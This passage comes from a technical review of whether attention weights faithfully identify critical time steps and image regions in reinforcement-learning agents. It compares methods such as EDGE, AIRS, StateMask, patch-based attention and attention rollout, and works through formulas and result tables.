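The objection about detached weights is a good one, and it applies equally to return predictors. The objection about exclusivity is less convincing when the aim is to find critical time points. Several explanations of a film review can all be useful, but someone who wants to know where an agent lost the game needs to know which step to look at, and two equally good rankings that disagree don't settle that.

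In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith erased some of the vectors that enter the attention layer and measured how this affected the model's decision. The weights were only noisy predictors of the vectors' importance. Misalignment between vectors and words doesn't explain this result, because the test measures the importance of the vectors themselves, even if each may contain information from the whole sentence. Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients can't show whether the weights misjudge the vectors or the vectors are misaligned with the words, because mixing between words could also lower the correlation.

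An attention weight can mislead partly because it multiplies a vector of unknown length. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes more than a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a correction for vector length among the proposed improvements. It also mentions Bastings and Filippova's question of why the faithfulness of attention should matter when saliency methods already exist.

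Whether attention weights are a faithful explanation seems to vary with the task. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, reports a study in which the weights agreed with other importance measures and with human judgment for tasks that involve two sequences, but were not faithful for tasks with only one. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) similarly reports that the weights are interpretable only if the model needs them and they do more than act as a gate. A return predictor reads a single sequence, the episode, so the first finding suggests that its weights are less likely to be faithful. This evidence is indirect, because an episode is very different from a sentence and little theory connects the two cases. As *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes, both sides of the original dispute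 relied mainly on experiments.

### Where attention over time has helped

Attention over time has nevertheless helped agents work out which earlier actions led to a later reward, a problem called credit assignment. *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret et al., 2019) trained a self-attention model to predict rewards from the preceding steps, then used the attention weights to give an agent extra reward at the earlier steps the model had relied on.

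Hung and colleagues, in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (2019), built an agent that uses attention to retrieve memories of earlier steps. When the strength of a retrieval exceeds a threshold, their method adds the agent's current estimate of future reward to the reward at the remembered step. The agent computes this strength before the softmax, so a longer episode doesn't dilute it. Chen and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that linking states across time helps when rewards come late.

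These methods succeed if the agent learns better, which is an easier standard to meet than faithfulness. If the weights assign credit to the wrong step in one episode but to the right step in most others, the errors can average out during training. An explanation of a single lost game covers only one episode, so if the weights pick out the wrong step, the explanation is wrong.

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that attention can mark critical steps. In their Key-to-Door task, the agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It receives a reward at the door only if it picked up the key, so we know in advance that picking up the key is critical. For this test, they modified the Decision Transformer to predict the return as well as the actions, and gave it the whole episode at once. In a successful episode that they show,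 attention was high near the steps where the agent picked up the key and reached the door.

This is a good result, and the version that produced it avoids two of the Atari model's problems, the short window and the missing return prediction. But the picture shows only one episode. It also superimposes the weights from all time steps, so the bias towards early tokens may have favoured the key, although that bias can't explain the attention near the door. Measuring how often the key ranks first, in both failed and successful episodes, would make the case much stronger.

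After training on 10,000 random trajectories in Key-to-Door, the Decision Transformer reached the goal in 94.6% of attempts, compared with 13.3% for a standard method that learns value estimates. But imitating the successful episodes worked in 95.1%. An agent can therefore solve the task without any model having identified the key as the decisive step, so the high success rate does not show that the Decision Transformer identified it.

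### Which failures come from misalignment

*Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (Wan, Li and Kusari, 2024) studies a driving agent that receives five numbers for its own vehicle and for each of six neighbours. Each attention head assigns one weight directly to each vehicle, with no feature map that could misalign weights and inputs. But the seven weights still add up to one at every time step, so they can only rank vehicles within a step, not the steps themselves.

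Wan and colleagues instead looked at how the weights change over time, and report that they change when the agent decides to change lane. These changes are a more promising signal than the weights themselves, because their size can differ between steps. However, the agent's inputs are defined by lane, such as the vehicle ahead in the left lane. Once the agent has changed lane, the same inputs describe different vehicles, so the weights would probably change anyway. Many lane changes also make no difference to the return.

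For attention within a frame, spatial misalignment does not affect a ranking of time points by the sum, maximum or entropy of the weights, because moving the weights to different cells changes none of these values. Liu and colleagues' conclusion about thresholds is still correct here, but for other reasons.

Misalignment in time causes errors in recurrent predictors and in transformers, where a vector at one step contains information from earlier steps. Removing it would correct the shift towards later steps, but it would not lengthen the Decision Transformer's window, make that model's attention weights serve to predict the return, or make softmax weights comparable between short and long episodes. It also would not make a weight proportional to the effect of its vector, which is the failure that Serrano and Smith measured.

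*Order in the Court* lists word-level training objectives as one improvement for language models, because they tie each hidden state more closely to its own word. A similar objective for time steps could show how much misalignment in time matters. A researcher could train two return predictors on the same episodes, one with this objective and one without, and rank the steps by attention in each. If replacing the agent's actions at the top 30 steps reduced its wins much more with the first predictor's ranking than with the second's, misalignment would be a large part of the problem.

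## Attention weights against other rankings of time steps

The attention result that Liu and colleagues used comes from an experiment in the *EDGE* paper. Guo and colleagues used attention, EDGE and three other methods to rank the time steps in the same recorded episodes. For each method, they then measured how much worse the agent did when it acted randomly at the top-ranked steps.

### How EDGE ranks the steps

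EDGE needs only the recorded states, actions and results, not the agent's network. A recurrent network processes episode $i$ and produces a vector $h^{(i)}_t$ for each step $t$. A small second network turns the vector for the last step into a vector $e^{(i)}$ for the whole episode.

A Gaussian process then converts each step into a single number, $f^{(i)}_t$. This is a probability model of an unknown function, built on the assumption that similar inputs give similar outputs. A formula called a kernel defines how similar two inputs are. EDGE adds two kernels together, so the link between step $t$ of episode $i$ and step $s$ of episode $j$ is

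$$\mathrm{cov}\big(f^{(i)}_t, f^{(j)}_s\big) = \alpha_t^2\, k_t\big(h^{(i)}_t, h^{(j)}_s\big) + \alpha_e^2\, k_e\big(e^{(i)}, e^{(j)}\big)$$

Each kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the vectors move apart. The first term links similar steps, whether or not they come from the same episode. The second links all the steps of two episodes that are similar overall.

The last part is a linear regression that predicts the final reward:

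$$y^{(i)} = \sum_t w_t f^{(i)}_t + \varepsilon$$

EDGE ranks the steps by their coefficients $w_t$. If a game can only be won or lost, EDGE has one set of coefficients per outcome and applies a softmax. The coefficients are the same for every episode, so step 120 has the same importance in every game of Pong. To explain a single episode, the user adds the steps that correlate strongly with the top-ranked ones. Guo and colleagues tried a version that calculates new coefficients for each episode, but its rankings were slightly less faithful.

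The other methods also learn to predict the result from the recording:

- The attention baseline is a recurrent network with an attention layer, and its weights rank the steps.
- Rationale Net selects some of the steps and predicts the result from those.
- The saliency baseline trains a recurrent network designed to counter vanishing saliency, a problem that gradient methods have with long sequences, and ranks steps by how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in each one. Guo and colleagues tried six variants and used the most faithful.
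- RUDDER divides the predicted reward among the steps.

### The fidelity score

Changing an action in a recorded episode would invalidate the rest of the recording, because the game would have continued differently. Guo and colleagues therefore rerun the game. They take the top $K$ steps of an episode, find the longest run of consecutive steps among them, and replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run. The agent then acts randomly until the end of the run, after which it follows its normal policy for the rest of the game.

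If the run has length $l$ in an episode of $T$ steps, and the final reward changes by $d$, the fidelity score is

$$\log p_l - \log p_d, \qquad p_l = \frac{l}{T}, \quad p_d = \frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change. Lower scores are better. Suppose the run covers 10 of 200 steps and the reward changes by half the maximum. The score is $\log 0.05 - \log 0.5$, or about −2.3.

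A single step that changes the reward by a twentieth of the maximum also scores −2.3, so a short run with a small effect can score the same as a longer run with a large effect. The score also leaves out every top-ranked step outside the longest run. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest testing several runs.

EDGE had the best score in all three games at every $K$ they tried. Attention did not consistently beat saliency or RUDDER.

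### Random actions at thirty steps

The second test applies the rankings to new games. Guo and colleagues applied each method to 2,000 episodes that the agent had won and found the 30 step numbers it most often marked as critical. They then made the agent act randomly at those 30 steps in 500 new games and recorded the change in its win rate. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this takes much less computation than the usual attack, which searches for a harmful change to the agent's observation at each chosen step.

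The three games are Pong and two contests between simulated humanoids. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and in Kick-And-Defend, a kicker shoots at a goalkeeper. The table shows the change in win rate for 10 and 30 steps, in percentage points, averaged over three repetitions.

| Game | Steps | RUDDER | Saliency | Attention | Rationale Net | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
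| Pong | 10 | −4.33 | −12.33 | −5.60 | −13.20 | −61.87 |
| Pong | 30 | −19.93 | −30.33 | −25.27 | −29.20 | −65.47 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 10 | −9.73 | −6.40 | −7.60 | −3.54 | −9.60 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 30 | −32.53 | −29.33 | −33.93 | −30.00 | −35.13 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10 | −6.60 | −6.00 | −5.93 | −2.40 | −8.67 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 30 | −21.80 | −37.87 | −41.20 | −7.13 | −43.47 |

With 30 steps, attention came a close second to EDGE in both humanoid games, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.35 and 0.28). Attention's one clear failure was in Pong, where it came fourth of five. EDGE did far more damage there with 10 steps than attention did with 30, and the difference between them at 30 steps was significant (p = 0.001).

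### Why misalignment does not explain the Pong result

Pong is the only one of the three games where the methods take images as input. In the humanoid games, each state is a list of 380 numbers. This seems to support Liu and colleagues, since attention did badly only where the input was an image.

But in this experiment, a convolutional network first turns each whole frame into one vector, and the attention layer then gives one weight to each time step. The cells within a frame have no separate weights, so a weight can't be matched to the wrong part of the frame. EDGE processed the frames through the same four-layer design, with its 16 coarse cells, and still produced the best ranking.

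Misalignment in time is not a good explanation for attention's bad rankings either. In the form that Guo and colleagues describe, $g(\theta(x) \odot x)$, the weights apply to the input steps themselves, before $g$ can mix in information from earlier steps. EDGE applies its coefficients at the output end of the model, where each $f_t$ already depends on earlier steps through the recurrent network and on other episodes through the Gaussian process. If this mixing were the main cause of bad rankings, EDGE should have done worse than attention.

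The baseline may not have had this form. According to the supplement, Guo and colleagues built it on code published by Sarah Wiegreffe, co-author of *Attention is not not Explanation*, and the models in that code apply their weights to hidden states. If they kept that design, the baseline would still have one weight per time step, so the argument about space would hold. EDGE would also still have at least as much mixing as the baseline.

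### Other explanations for the failure

One of Guo and colleagues' two explanations is that attention weights don't faithfully reflect what the predictor has learned. To test this, they kept only the top $K$ steps of each recording, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the predictor still recognised the true result. Attention did not consistently beat saliency or RUDDER, which fits their explanation. But some rankings did well on this test and badly in the replayed games.

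Their other explanation is that attention ignores links between episodes. They did not run EDGE without its episode kernel, so the experiment doesn't measure how much those links contribute.

A third possibility is that attention marked steps that reveal the result but don't cause it. The attention model predicted the winner in 99.9% of the Pong test episodes, the same as EDGE. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, one frame is enough to see that the agent has won the point, but random actions at that moment don't hurt the agent. A model that put its weight on such frames would predict perfectly, and its weights could be entirely faithful, yet the attack would fail. Checking whether the 30 steps attention selected come after the agent's last hit would test this.

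In Pong, attention may have done no better than a random choice of steps. Guo and colleagues report no figure for 30 randomly chosen steps (Liu and colleagues later added such a baseline to their own comparison), but the saliency result gives a hint. Guo and colleagues note in their supplement that the saliency method's network was so biased towards wins in Pong that it could not recognise losing episodes. Its ranking still reduced the win rate by 30.33 points, compared with 25.27 for attention. Since a ranking from such a poor model lowered the win rate this much, attention's smaller reduction is weak evidence that it found important steps.

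The supplement also includes a much simpler ranking for Pong, taken from earlier work on attacks. It scores each state by the gap between the agent's most and least likely actions,

$$\max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s)$$

and picks the states with the largest gaps. Random actions at 30 such steps reduced the win rate by 62.33 points, nearly as much as EDGE's 65.47. This method needs the agent's action probabilities, which EDGE does not, but it involves no return predictor and no links between episodes. Attention's large deficit in Pong therefore doesn't show that a good ranking requires a Gaussian process.

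### Positions in an episode, not moments

The attack applies the same 30 step numbers to every new game, so it tests whether a method can find time steps that are usually important. A method could correctly identify the decisive moment of every recorded game and still do badly if that moment comes at different steps in different games.

Suppose each game has one decisive hit, which is equally likely to fall on any step from 51 to 150. Even a perfect method can choose only 30 of these 100 step numbers, so it would catch the hit in 30% of new games. If the hit could fall on any of the 200 steps, a perfect method would do no better than chance.

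The test particularly suits EDGE because it learns one importance value per step number. An attention model gives each episode its own weights, and collecting the most common steps discards what was specific to each game.

This doesn't account for attention's poor result in Pong, however. The agent lost 62 points when it acted randomly at only 10 fixed steps chosen by EDGE, so the important moments must fall at fairly similar steps across games. Guo and colleagues note that an agent's games usually start from similar states and then follow the same policy, which would explain the similarity. If attention had consistently marked those moments in the recordings, they would have appeared among its 30 most common steps.

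Padding may have hurt the attention baseline too. In these three games, Guo and colleagues padded shorter episodes to 200 steps. If a new game ends at step 150, an attack at step 190 has no effect. A ranking that mostly picked late steps would waste many of its 30 choices, though the published results don't show whether attention's ranking was like this.

### Repairing lost games

Two further tests use episodes that the agent lost. In the first, Guo and colleagues replayed each losing episode 10 times with random actions at its five most important consecutive steps. Whenever this turned a loss into a win, they stored the states and the new actions in a table, which the agent used in 500 new games. Each episode has its own critical steps, so this test addresses more directly where a particular game was lost.

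Attention did worse in this test. With attention, the agent's win rate rose by 0.44 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 0.57 in Kick-And-Defend, the smallest gains of the five methods. EDGE's gains were 2.91 and 1.21. In Pong, the win rate fell by 0.58 points with attention and rose by 2.75 with EDGE.

These changes are all small, and some depend heavily on the settings. When Guo and colleagues increased the number of replays in Pong from 10 to 30, EDGE's gain fell to 0.80 points, while RUDDER's was 3.28. Attention ranked second in the humanoid games but not in a test on individual episodes.

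In the second test, the runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass faced an opponent that was trained to confuse it and won by deliberately falling over. Guo and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner at the steps each method marked as critical in episodes the runner had lost. The runner's win rate rose by 25.10 points with attention, compared with 12.69 for saliency, 8.54 for RUDDER and 35.30 for EDGE. The attention weights seem to have been useful here, although EDGE was again clearly better.

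### AIRS: a comparison with a random baseline

*AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, USENIX Security 2023) compares attention with another ranking method in security and driving tasks. One agent steers a car, another alters malware to avoid detection, a third decides when a dishonest cryptocurrency miner should reveal its blocks, and a fourth moves through a computer network, tested in two layouts.

AIRS passes the states through a recurrent network to get hidden states $x_t$, and predicts the final reward as

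$$r = \sum_t \theta(x_t)\, g(x_t) + b$$

where $\theta$ and $g$ are two small networks. The size of $\theta(x_t)$ gives the importance of step $t$, so every episode gets its own ranking. A penalty during training keeps these coefficients honest. When $x_t$ changes slightly, the prediction changes by

$$\theta(x_t)\,\nabla g(x_t) + g(x_t)\,\nabla \theta(x_t)$$

and the penalty pushes the second term towards zero. The coefficient then stays nearly constant for small changes, as it would in an ordinary linear regression.

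To score a ranking, Yu and colleagues replaced the actions at the top step, or in a short window of steps for the long tasks, with random ones. They then divided the change in reward by the change from randomly selected steps:

$$\text{RRD} = \frac{|R_{\text{select}} - R_{\text{origin}}|}{|R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{origin}}|}$$

If the selected steps change the reward by 6 and random steps change it by 2, the score is 3. A score of 1 means the ranking is no better than chance. The score addresses two weaknesses of the EDGE attack by including a random baseline and using the steps selected for each episode.

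AIRS scored higher than attention in all five settings. Neither kind of misalignment can explain the difference. Even the driving agent receives a list of numbers instead of an image, so there is no attention map over image cells. Yu and colleagues also attached the attention layer to the output of a recurrent network, where AIRS applies its coefficients, so both methods rank hidden states that contain information from earlier steps.

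They suggest that attention performs poorly on long episodes. This fits the results for driving, where episodes are long and AIRS had a large lead, and for cryptocurrency mining, where episodes are short and the lead was smaller. But length is probably not the whole explanation, because the lead was also large in one of the two network layouts, where episodes are relatively short, and small in malware mutation, where they are long.

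Attention's importance scores were stable across 10 training runs, varying almost as little as those of AIRS and less than those of the gradient methods. If the scores were put on a common scale before being compared, this suggests that attention's weaker rankings are not simply random. Otherwise, the variation may be low because softmax weights over a long episode are all small, which makes the distance between two sets of them small too.

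The AIRS score also has limits. When Yu and colleagues randomized up to 30% of the steps in driving, every method, including AIRS, scored below 1. They think such long stretches of random actions end the episode early whichever steps are chosen. The EDGE attack randomizes 15% of a 200-step episode, so the number of random actions may also cause part of the damage in its 30-step results.

### Later comparisons

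The two experiments are not independent, because Wenbo Guo and Xinyu Xing co-wrote both papers. They also co-wrote *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which reran EDGE but has no attention baseline in its main results. *StateMask* trained a second network to replace as many of the agent's actions as possible with random ones without changing the agent's expected reward. The critical steps are those where this network keeps the agent's action.

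When Cheng and colleagues attacked a tenth of the steps, EDGE reduced the win rate in Pong by 63.04 points, close to the 64.00 that Guo and colleagues had reported for 20 of 200 steps. StateMask reduced it by 84.90. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, EDGE reduced the win rate by only 2.64 points, compared with 29.33 in the earlier paper, while StateMask reduced it by 35.93. Cheng and colleagues followed the same attack method, but differences in the agents or settings could explain why EDGE had a smaller effect than before. Whatever the reason, attention's near tie with EDGE in You-Shall-Not-Pass is weak evidence for attention, because EDGE does not perform reliably in that game.

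*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends StateMask to games with several agents. The agents share the states they have already tested so that they don't all search the same ones.

Researchers also still use attention to rank steps, but with corrections. *AttnSR* (2026) turns attention into extra rewards for individual steps in long tasks. It first reduces the weight of recent steps, using a measure of how close each step is to the end:

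$$d_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(K-k)-1}{4}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of the final step. The measure is 1 for the step just before it and 0.37 for the step four places earlier. The method standardizes this measure and the logarithm of the attention weight, then subtracts a quarter of the standardized measure from the standardized logarithm. The size of the correction is fixed in advance, so it also lowers the rank of a late step that was decisive.

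The method then combines each step's shares across the network's layers with a geometric mean, which favours steps with similar shares across layers. A step with shares of 0.4 and 0.1 in two layers gets 0.2 before rescaling, while a step with 0.25 in both gets 0.25. An ordinary average would give both steps 0.25.

The attention baseline in the EDGE experiment has only one attention layer, so only the first correction would apply to it. If reducing the weight of late steps made the Pong attack much stronger, the main fault of attention there would probably be a bias towards the end of the game.

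## Corrections in space: aligned layers and tracing attention back to pixels

Drawing each attention weight at the centre of its cell's receptive field removes the offset from a map, but the weight still refers to a wide area of the frame. To narrow that area, a designer can build the network so that it computes attention while each cell still matches a small patch of pixels, or a researcher can keep the network unchanged and trace its attention back to the input.

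### The Interpretable Feature Extractor

Pham and Cangelosi took the first route. Their Interpretable Feature Extractor replaces the front part of an agent's network. They built it mainly into Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines several improvements to how the agent learns.

The first part consists of convolutional layers whose windows lie edge to edge. With the layer sizes Pham and Cangelosi published, a 3 by 3 window with a stride of 3 reduces the 84 by 84 frame to 28 by 28 cells, and a 2 by 2 window with a stride of 2 reduces that to 14 by 14. Each of the 196 cells therefore depends on one 6 by 6 pixel square, and the squares tile the frame. Enlarging the map sixfold puts each weight exactly over its cell's square. DQN's final grid, by comparison, has 49 cells that each depend on a square 36 pixels wide.

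The second part, the mask, uses two fully connected layers to turn each cell's vector into a score. A softmax over the cells turns the scores into weights, and each weight multiplies its cell's vector. As in Itaya and colleagues' agent, the later layers still receive the full grid. The mask gives one attention map per frame, while Mott and colleagues' agent produces four.

The third part is a set of ordinary overlapping layers, which can mix the cells freely because the network has already computed the mask. Pham and Cangelosi added them because the agent learns less well with non-overlapping layers alone, which they attribute to a lack of parameter sharing. But parameter sharing normally means that a convolution uses the same filter at every placement, which it does whatever the stride. A more likely problem is that non-overlapping layers split an object that lies on the border between two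 squares, so no cell contains all of it. The overlapping layers can recombine the halves.

### What the Atari scores show

Pham and Cangelosi trained four networks on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames each. The table gives the networks' scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The two columns of the published table are swapped here.

| Network | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
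| Baseline | 139.75% | 922.43% |
| Overlapping layers with a mask | 145.99% | 955.48% |
| Non-overlapping layers and mask only | 133.52% | 896.16% |
| Full extractor | 157.21% | 944.36% |

The baseline's printed median is 922.43% and its mean is 139.75%. With that median, the agent must score at least 922.43% in at least 29 games, so its scores in the other 28 would have to average about −671% to bring the mean down to 139.75%. It would have to play far worse than random in many games, so the columns are almost certainly swapped.

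Read this way, the full extractor has the best median, and the version with overlapping layers before the mask has the best mean. Leaving out the third part lowers the median by about 24 percentage points and the mean by about 48. These differences are modest, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. Aligning the cells doesn't appear to lower scores much if overlapping layers follow.

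The comparison with Mott and colleagues' agent covers only six games, because their code was not public and their agent needs 200 million frames of training. On these games, the extractor has a median of 1,549.71% and a mean of 1,969.82%, compared with 1,513.4% and 1,796.6% for their agent. Over all 57 games, however, Mott and colleagues reported a median of 407.1%, far above the extractor's 157.21%. Longer training could explain much of that gap. Taken at face value, the printed median of 944.36% would instead suggest that the extractor plays better.

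### Whether the mask is in the right place

The version with overlapping layers before the mask makes this almost a controlled test of alignment. In the examples from Pong and Enduro, its masks are blurred and displaced, while the extractor's masks sit on the ball and the cars. But Pham and Cangelosi judged the difference by eye, and they describe their claim of clear masks in all 57 games as intuitive. Atari games keep object positions in memory, so they could have measured how much of the weight in each version's masks falls on the ball in the same set of frames.

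The claim about all 57 games also doesn't cover every training run. In some games, including Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge, the agent could get stuck doing nothing. The picture then stayed still and the masks blurred, so Pham and Cangelosi ran several experiments on such games.

The design is inherently limited because each score depends only on the contents of one square. If two identical bullets in Space Invaders fall in the same place within their squares, they get the same weight, even if one is about to hit the ship and the other is far away. The mask can therefore show that bullets matter to the agent in general, but not which bullet made the ship dodge. Mott and colleagues' agent can tell the two apart because its queries depend on its memory and can include a position.

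This may explain another of Pham and Cangelosi's findings. When they ran an agent trained on the game Krull in Hero, and one trained on Hero in Krull, the masks partly carried over. They take this as evidence that the mask stays reliable in unfamiliar scenes. It could equally mean that the mask marks anything that stands out from the background, whether or not the agent can use it.

Nor does alignment help with time. The total weight still can't rank frames, and the four-frame stack still leaves a trail behind moving objects.

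### An agent that receives only positions

An agent can also do without convolutions. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, cut each colour frame of 96 by 96 pixels into 529 patches of 7 by 7 pixels, placed 4 pixels apart. The patches then vote on which of them matter. If each row of $X$ holds the $d_{\text{in}} = 147$ numbers of one patch, and $W_k$ and $W_q$ are learned matrices that reduce them to four, the votes are

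$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\right)$$

with the softmax taken along each row. Row $i$ shows how patch $i$ divides its single vote, and the sum of column $j$ is the importance of patch $j$. With three patches that vote (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the totals are 1.8, 0.7 and 0.5.

The agent keeps the 10 patches with the highest totals and passes only the coordinates of their centres to a small LSTM, which chooses the action. Gradients cannot pass through the top-10 selection, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent's 3,667 parameters with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants of the parameters and moves towards those that score best.

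Neighbouring patches overlap by 3 pixels, but this doesn't displace them, because the software draws each patch where it was cut out. The 10 patches cover at most about 5% of the frame. The rest of the frame still has some influence, because every patch helps determine which 10 are kept and the LSTM retains earlier positions.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the agent ignores the rest by changing things that don't matter to the task. The table shows average scores over 100 episodes of a car-racing game. The world model is an agent that relies on a compressed summary of each frame, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method.

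| Version of the game | Patch agent | World model | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 914 | 901 | 865 |
| Different road and grass colours | 866 | 655 | 505 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 | 615 |
| Red blob beside the road | 898 | 446 | 855 |

In a shooting game where the agent has to dodge fireballs, a new floor texture hardly changed the patch agent's score (1,125 to 1,120), while the world model's fell from 959 to 218. This is better evidence than a picture of the attention map because it links the map to behaviour. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that suit an attention-based agent and left the objects it depends on unaltered. When they added a second lane beside the road in a driving game, the agent crossed over and drove on the new lane.

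Tang and colleagues' most instructive result comes from an agent trained with random noise in place of the grass. Its patches always lay on the noise and never on the road, yet it scored 577 on average. With 20 patches instead of 10, the average was 660. They call this a noise-avoiding policy. The positions of the noise show where the road isn't, which is apparently enough to drive fairly well. The attention map is exactly aligned with the input and marks the only positions the agent received, but a viewer would probably conclude that the agent was ignoring the road.

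A milder case occurs in the shooting game, where some patches settle on a portrait in the panel at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the agent uses these fixed points to judge its distance from the fireballs. They could have tested this by moving the portrait, but did not.

Saulières describes another way to restrict attention to part of the frame. The agent uses one frame to predict a point to look at in the next, and applies attention to the region around that point. The resulting attention map can show location precisely, but it reflects a choice made one step earlier.

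### Finer maps and human gaze

Nikulin and colleagues instead varied the resolution of the grid, comparing Dense, their agent with small windows, to an agent with DQN's layers. They also measured how well the maps matched the eye movements of people playing the same games, whereas most of this literature offers only pictures.

One measure, normalized scanpath saliency, first rescales a map $s$ to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With $\hat s$ for the rescaled map and $f_{ij}$ for the number of times people looked at pixel $(i,j)$, the score is

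$$\text{NSS} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,\hat s_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}}$$

A score of 1 means that the pixels people looked at were, on average, one standard deviation brighter than the rest of the map; chance would give 0. Dense sums its cells after applying attention, so the fairest comparison is with the version of the other agent that does the same.

| Game | DQN's layers | DQN's layers, cells added | Dense, cells added |
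|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Enduro | 1.59 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.14 |
| Seaquest | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Space Invaders | 1.66 | 1.57 | −0.23 |

Nikulin and colleagues conclude that no agent is clearly the best but that all of them do better than chance. Dense's negative scores in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders contradict the second claim.

These scores may overrate the coarse maps, because drawing whole receptive fields brightens the middle of a map and players tend to look near the middle of the screen. Nikulin and colleagues also reported the shuffled AUC, which corrects for this by measuring how well a map separates where people looked in this frame from where they looked in other frames. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance, Dense beat both versions with DQN's layers in four of the five games. It scored 0.693 in Seaquest, compared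 with 0.453 and 0.486, but only 0.419 in Space Invaders. Its results also varied a lot between training runs, so this is weak evidence that smaller receptive fields give better-placed maps.

Matching human gaze is in any case a test of plausibility and not of faithfulness.

### Gradients from the attention weights

The second route leaves the trained network unchanged. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, added an attention module to Rainbow so that the agent learns which regions of the input are important. In their table of earlier work, Nikulin and colleagues list the maps from this agent as Jacobians, which are tables of derivatives. A simple map of this kind takes one attention weight $\alpha_c$ and records how strongly it responds to a small change in each pixel $x_p$:

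$$G_c(p) = \left|\frac{\partial \alpha_c}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

This approach gives every pixel its own value, so the attention map doesn't need to be enlarged. It can also show which part of a receptive field matters. If a cell's score depends on a ball near the edge of its field, the derivatives should be largest around the ball.

One weakness is the assumption that small changes reveal what matters. Softmax makes this a poor assumption when attention is concentrated. The derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is

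$$\frac{\partial \alpha_c}{\partial e_c} = \alpha_c(1-\alpha_c)$$

which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a weight of 0.99. The map therefore fades when nearly all the attention is on one cell, the very case in which an attention map is easiest to interpret. Taking derivatives of the score before the softmax avoids this. It also confines the map to the cell's own receptive field, whereas a softmax weight responds to changes anywhere in the frame.

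Even then, the map shows only which pixels affect the cell's weight. The cell also passes on a vector of values, and a pixel can affect those values without affecting the weight. For example, if an agent always attends to its oxygen gauge, the derivatives of the weight may highlight the gauge's outline, even though the action depends on how full the gauge is.

Nikulin and colleagues consider Jacobians more mathematically sound than enlarging the attention map, but extremely noisy. They drew whole receptive fields as a compromise.

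*Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works* (2019) starts from the chosen action instead of the attention weights. Blurring each part of the frame in turn takes too much computation with a stack of frames, so the researchers used a method based on Grad-CAM. It uses the gradients of the action's output to decide how much each filter's responses should count, then adds them up into one map specific to that action. But the gradients stop at a feature map, and the researchers enlarged the result to the size of the frame by blending neighbouring values. They describe the maps as accurate, although enlarging them can bring back the offset that tracing to the pixels would avoid.

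### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema published attention rollout in 2020 to account for the mixing of tokens in a transformer. The method multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers to estimate how much of each original token reaches the final layer.

Suppose an agent represents a frame with three tokens, for the ball, the paddle and the background, and reads its action from the paddle's token after two layers. In the first layer, the ball and paddle tokens attend only to themselves, while the background token gives 0.8 of its attention to the ball and 0.2 to itself. With the tokens in that order, the attention matrix is

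$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, the paddle token's attention is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). A map of this layer would have a bright patch on the background and almost nothing on the ball.

A transformer layer adds the result of attention to the token's existing vector, and rollout assumes that the two count equally. It therefore averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for a token that stays as it is:

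$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I$$

After this step, the background's row in the first layer is (0.4, 0, 0.6), and the paddle's row in the second is (0.05, 0.55, 0.4). Multiplying the paddle's row by the first layer's matrix gives

$$0.05\,(1,0,0) + 0.55\,(0,1,0) + 0.4\,(0.4,0,0.6) = (0.21,\ 0.55,\ 0.24)$$

The ball's share has risen from 0.1 in the second layer's map to 0.21 because the background token contained information about the ball. Its share is now nearly as large as the background's.

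The result depends heavily on assuming equal halves. If the layers replaced each vector instead of adding to it, the same calculation without the identity matrix would give (0.74, 0.1, 0.16), and the ball would dominate. In a trained network, the balance can differ between layers and tokens.

Rollout also ignores the tokens' value vectors. If the background token were an attention sink with a value vector close to zero, it would contribute almost nothing to the output despite its attention weight of 0.8, but rollout would still assign the ball 0.16 through that token. Because rollout uses only the attention weights, it also gives the same map for moving the paddle up as for moving it down.

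In models that read a trajectory in order, rollout strengthens the bias towards early tokens with every layer. With three tokens, six layers and each token attending equally to itself and those before it, rollout attributes 73% of the last token to the first, 18% to the second and 9% to itself.

### Relevance propagation

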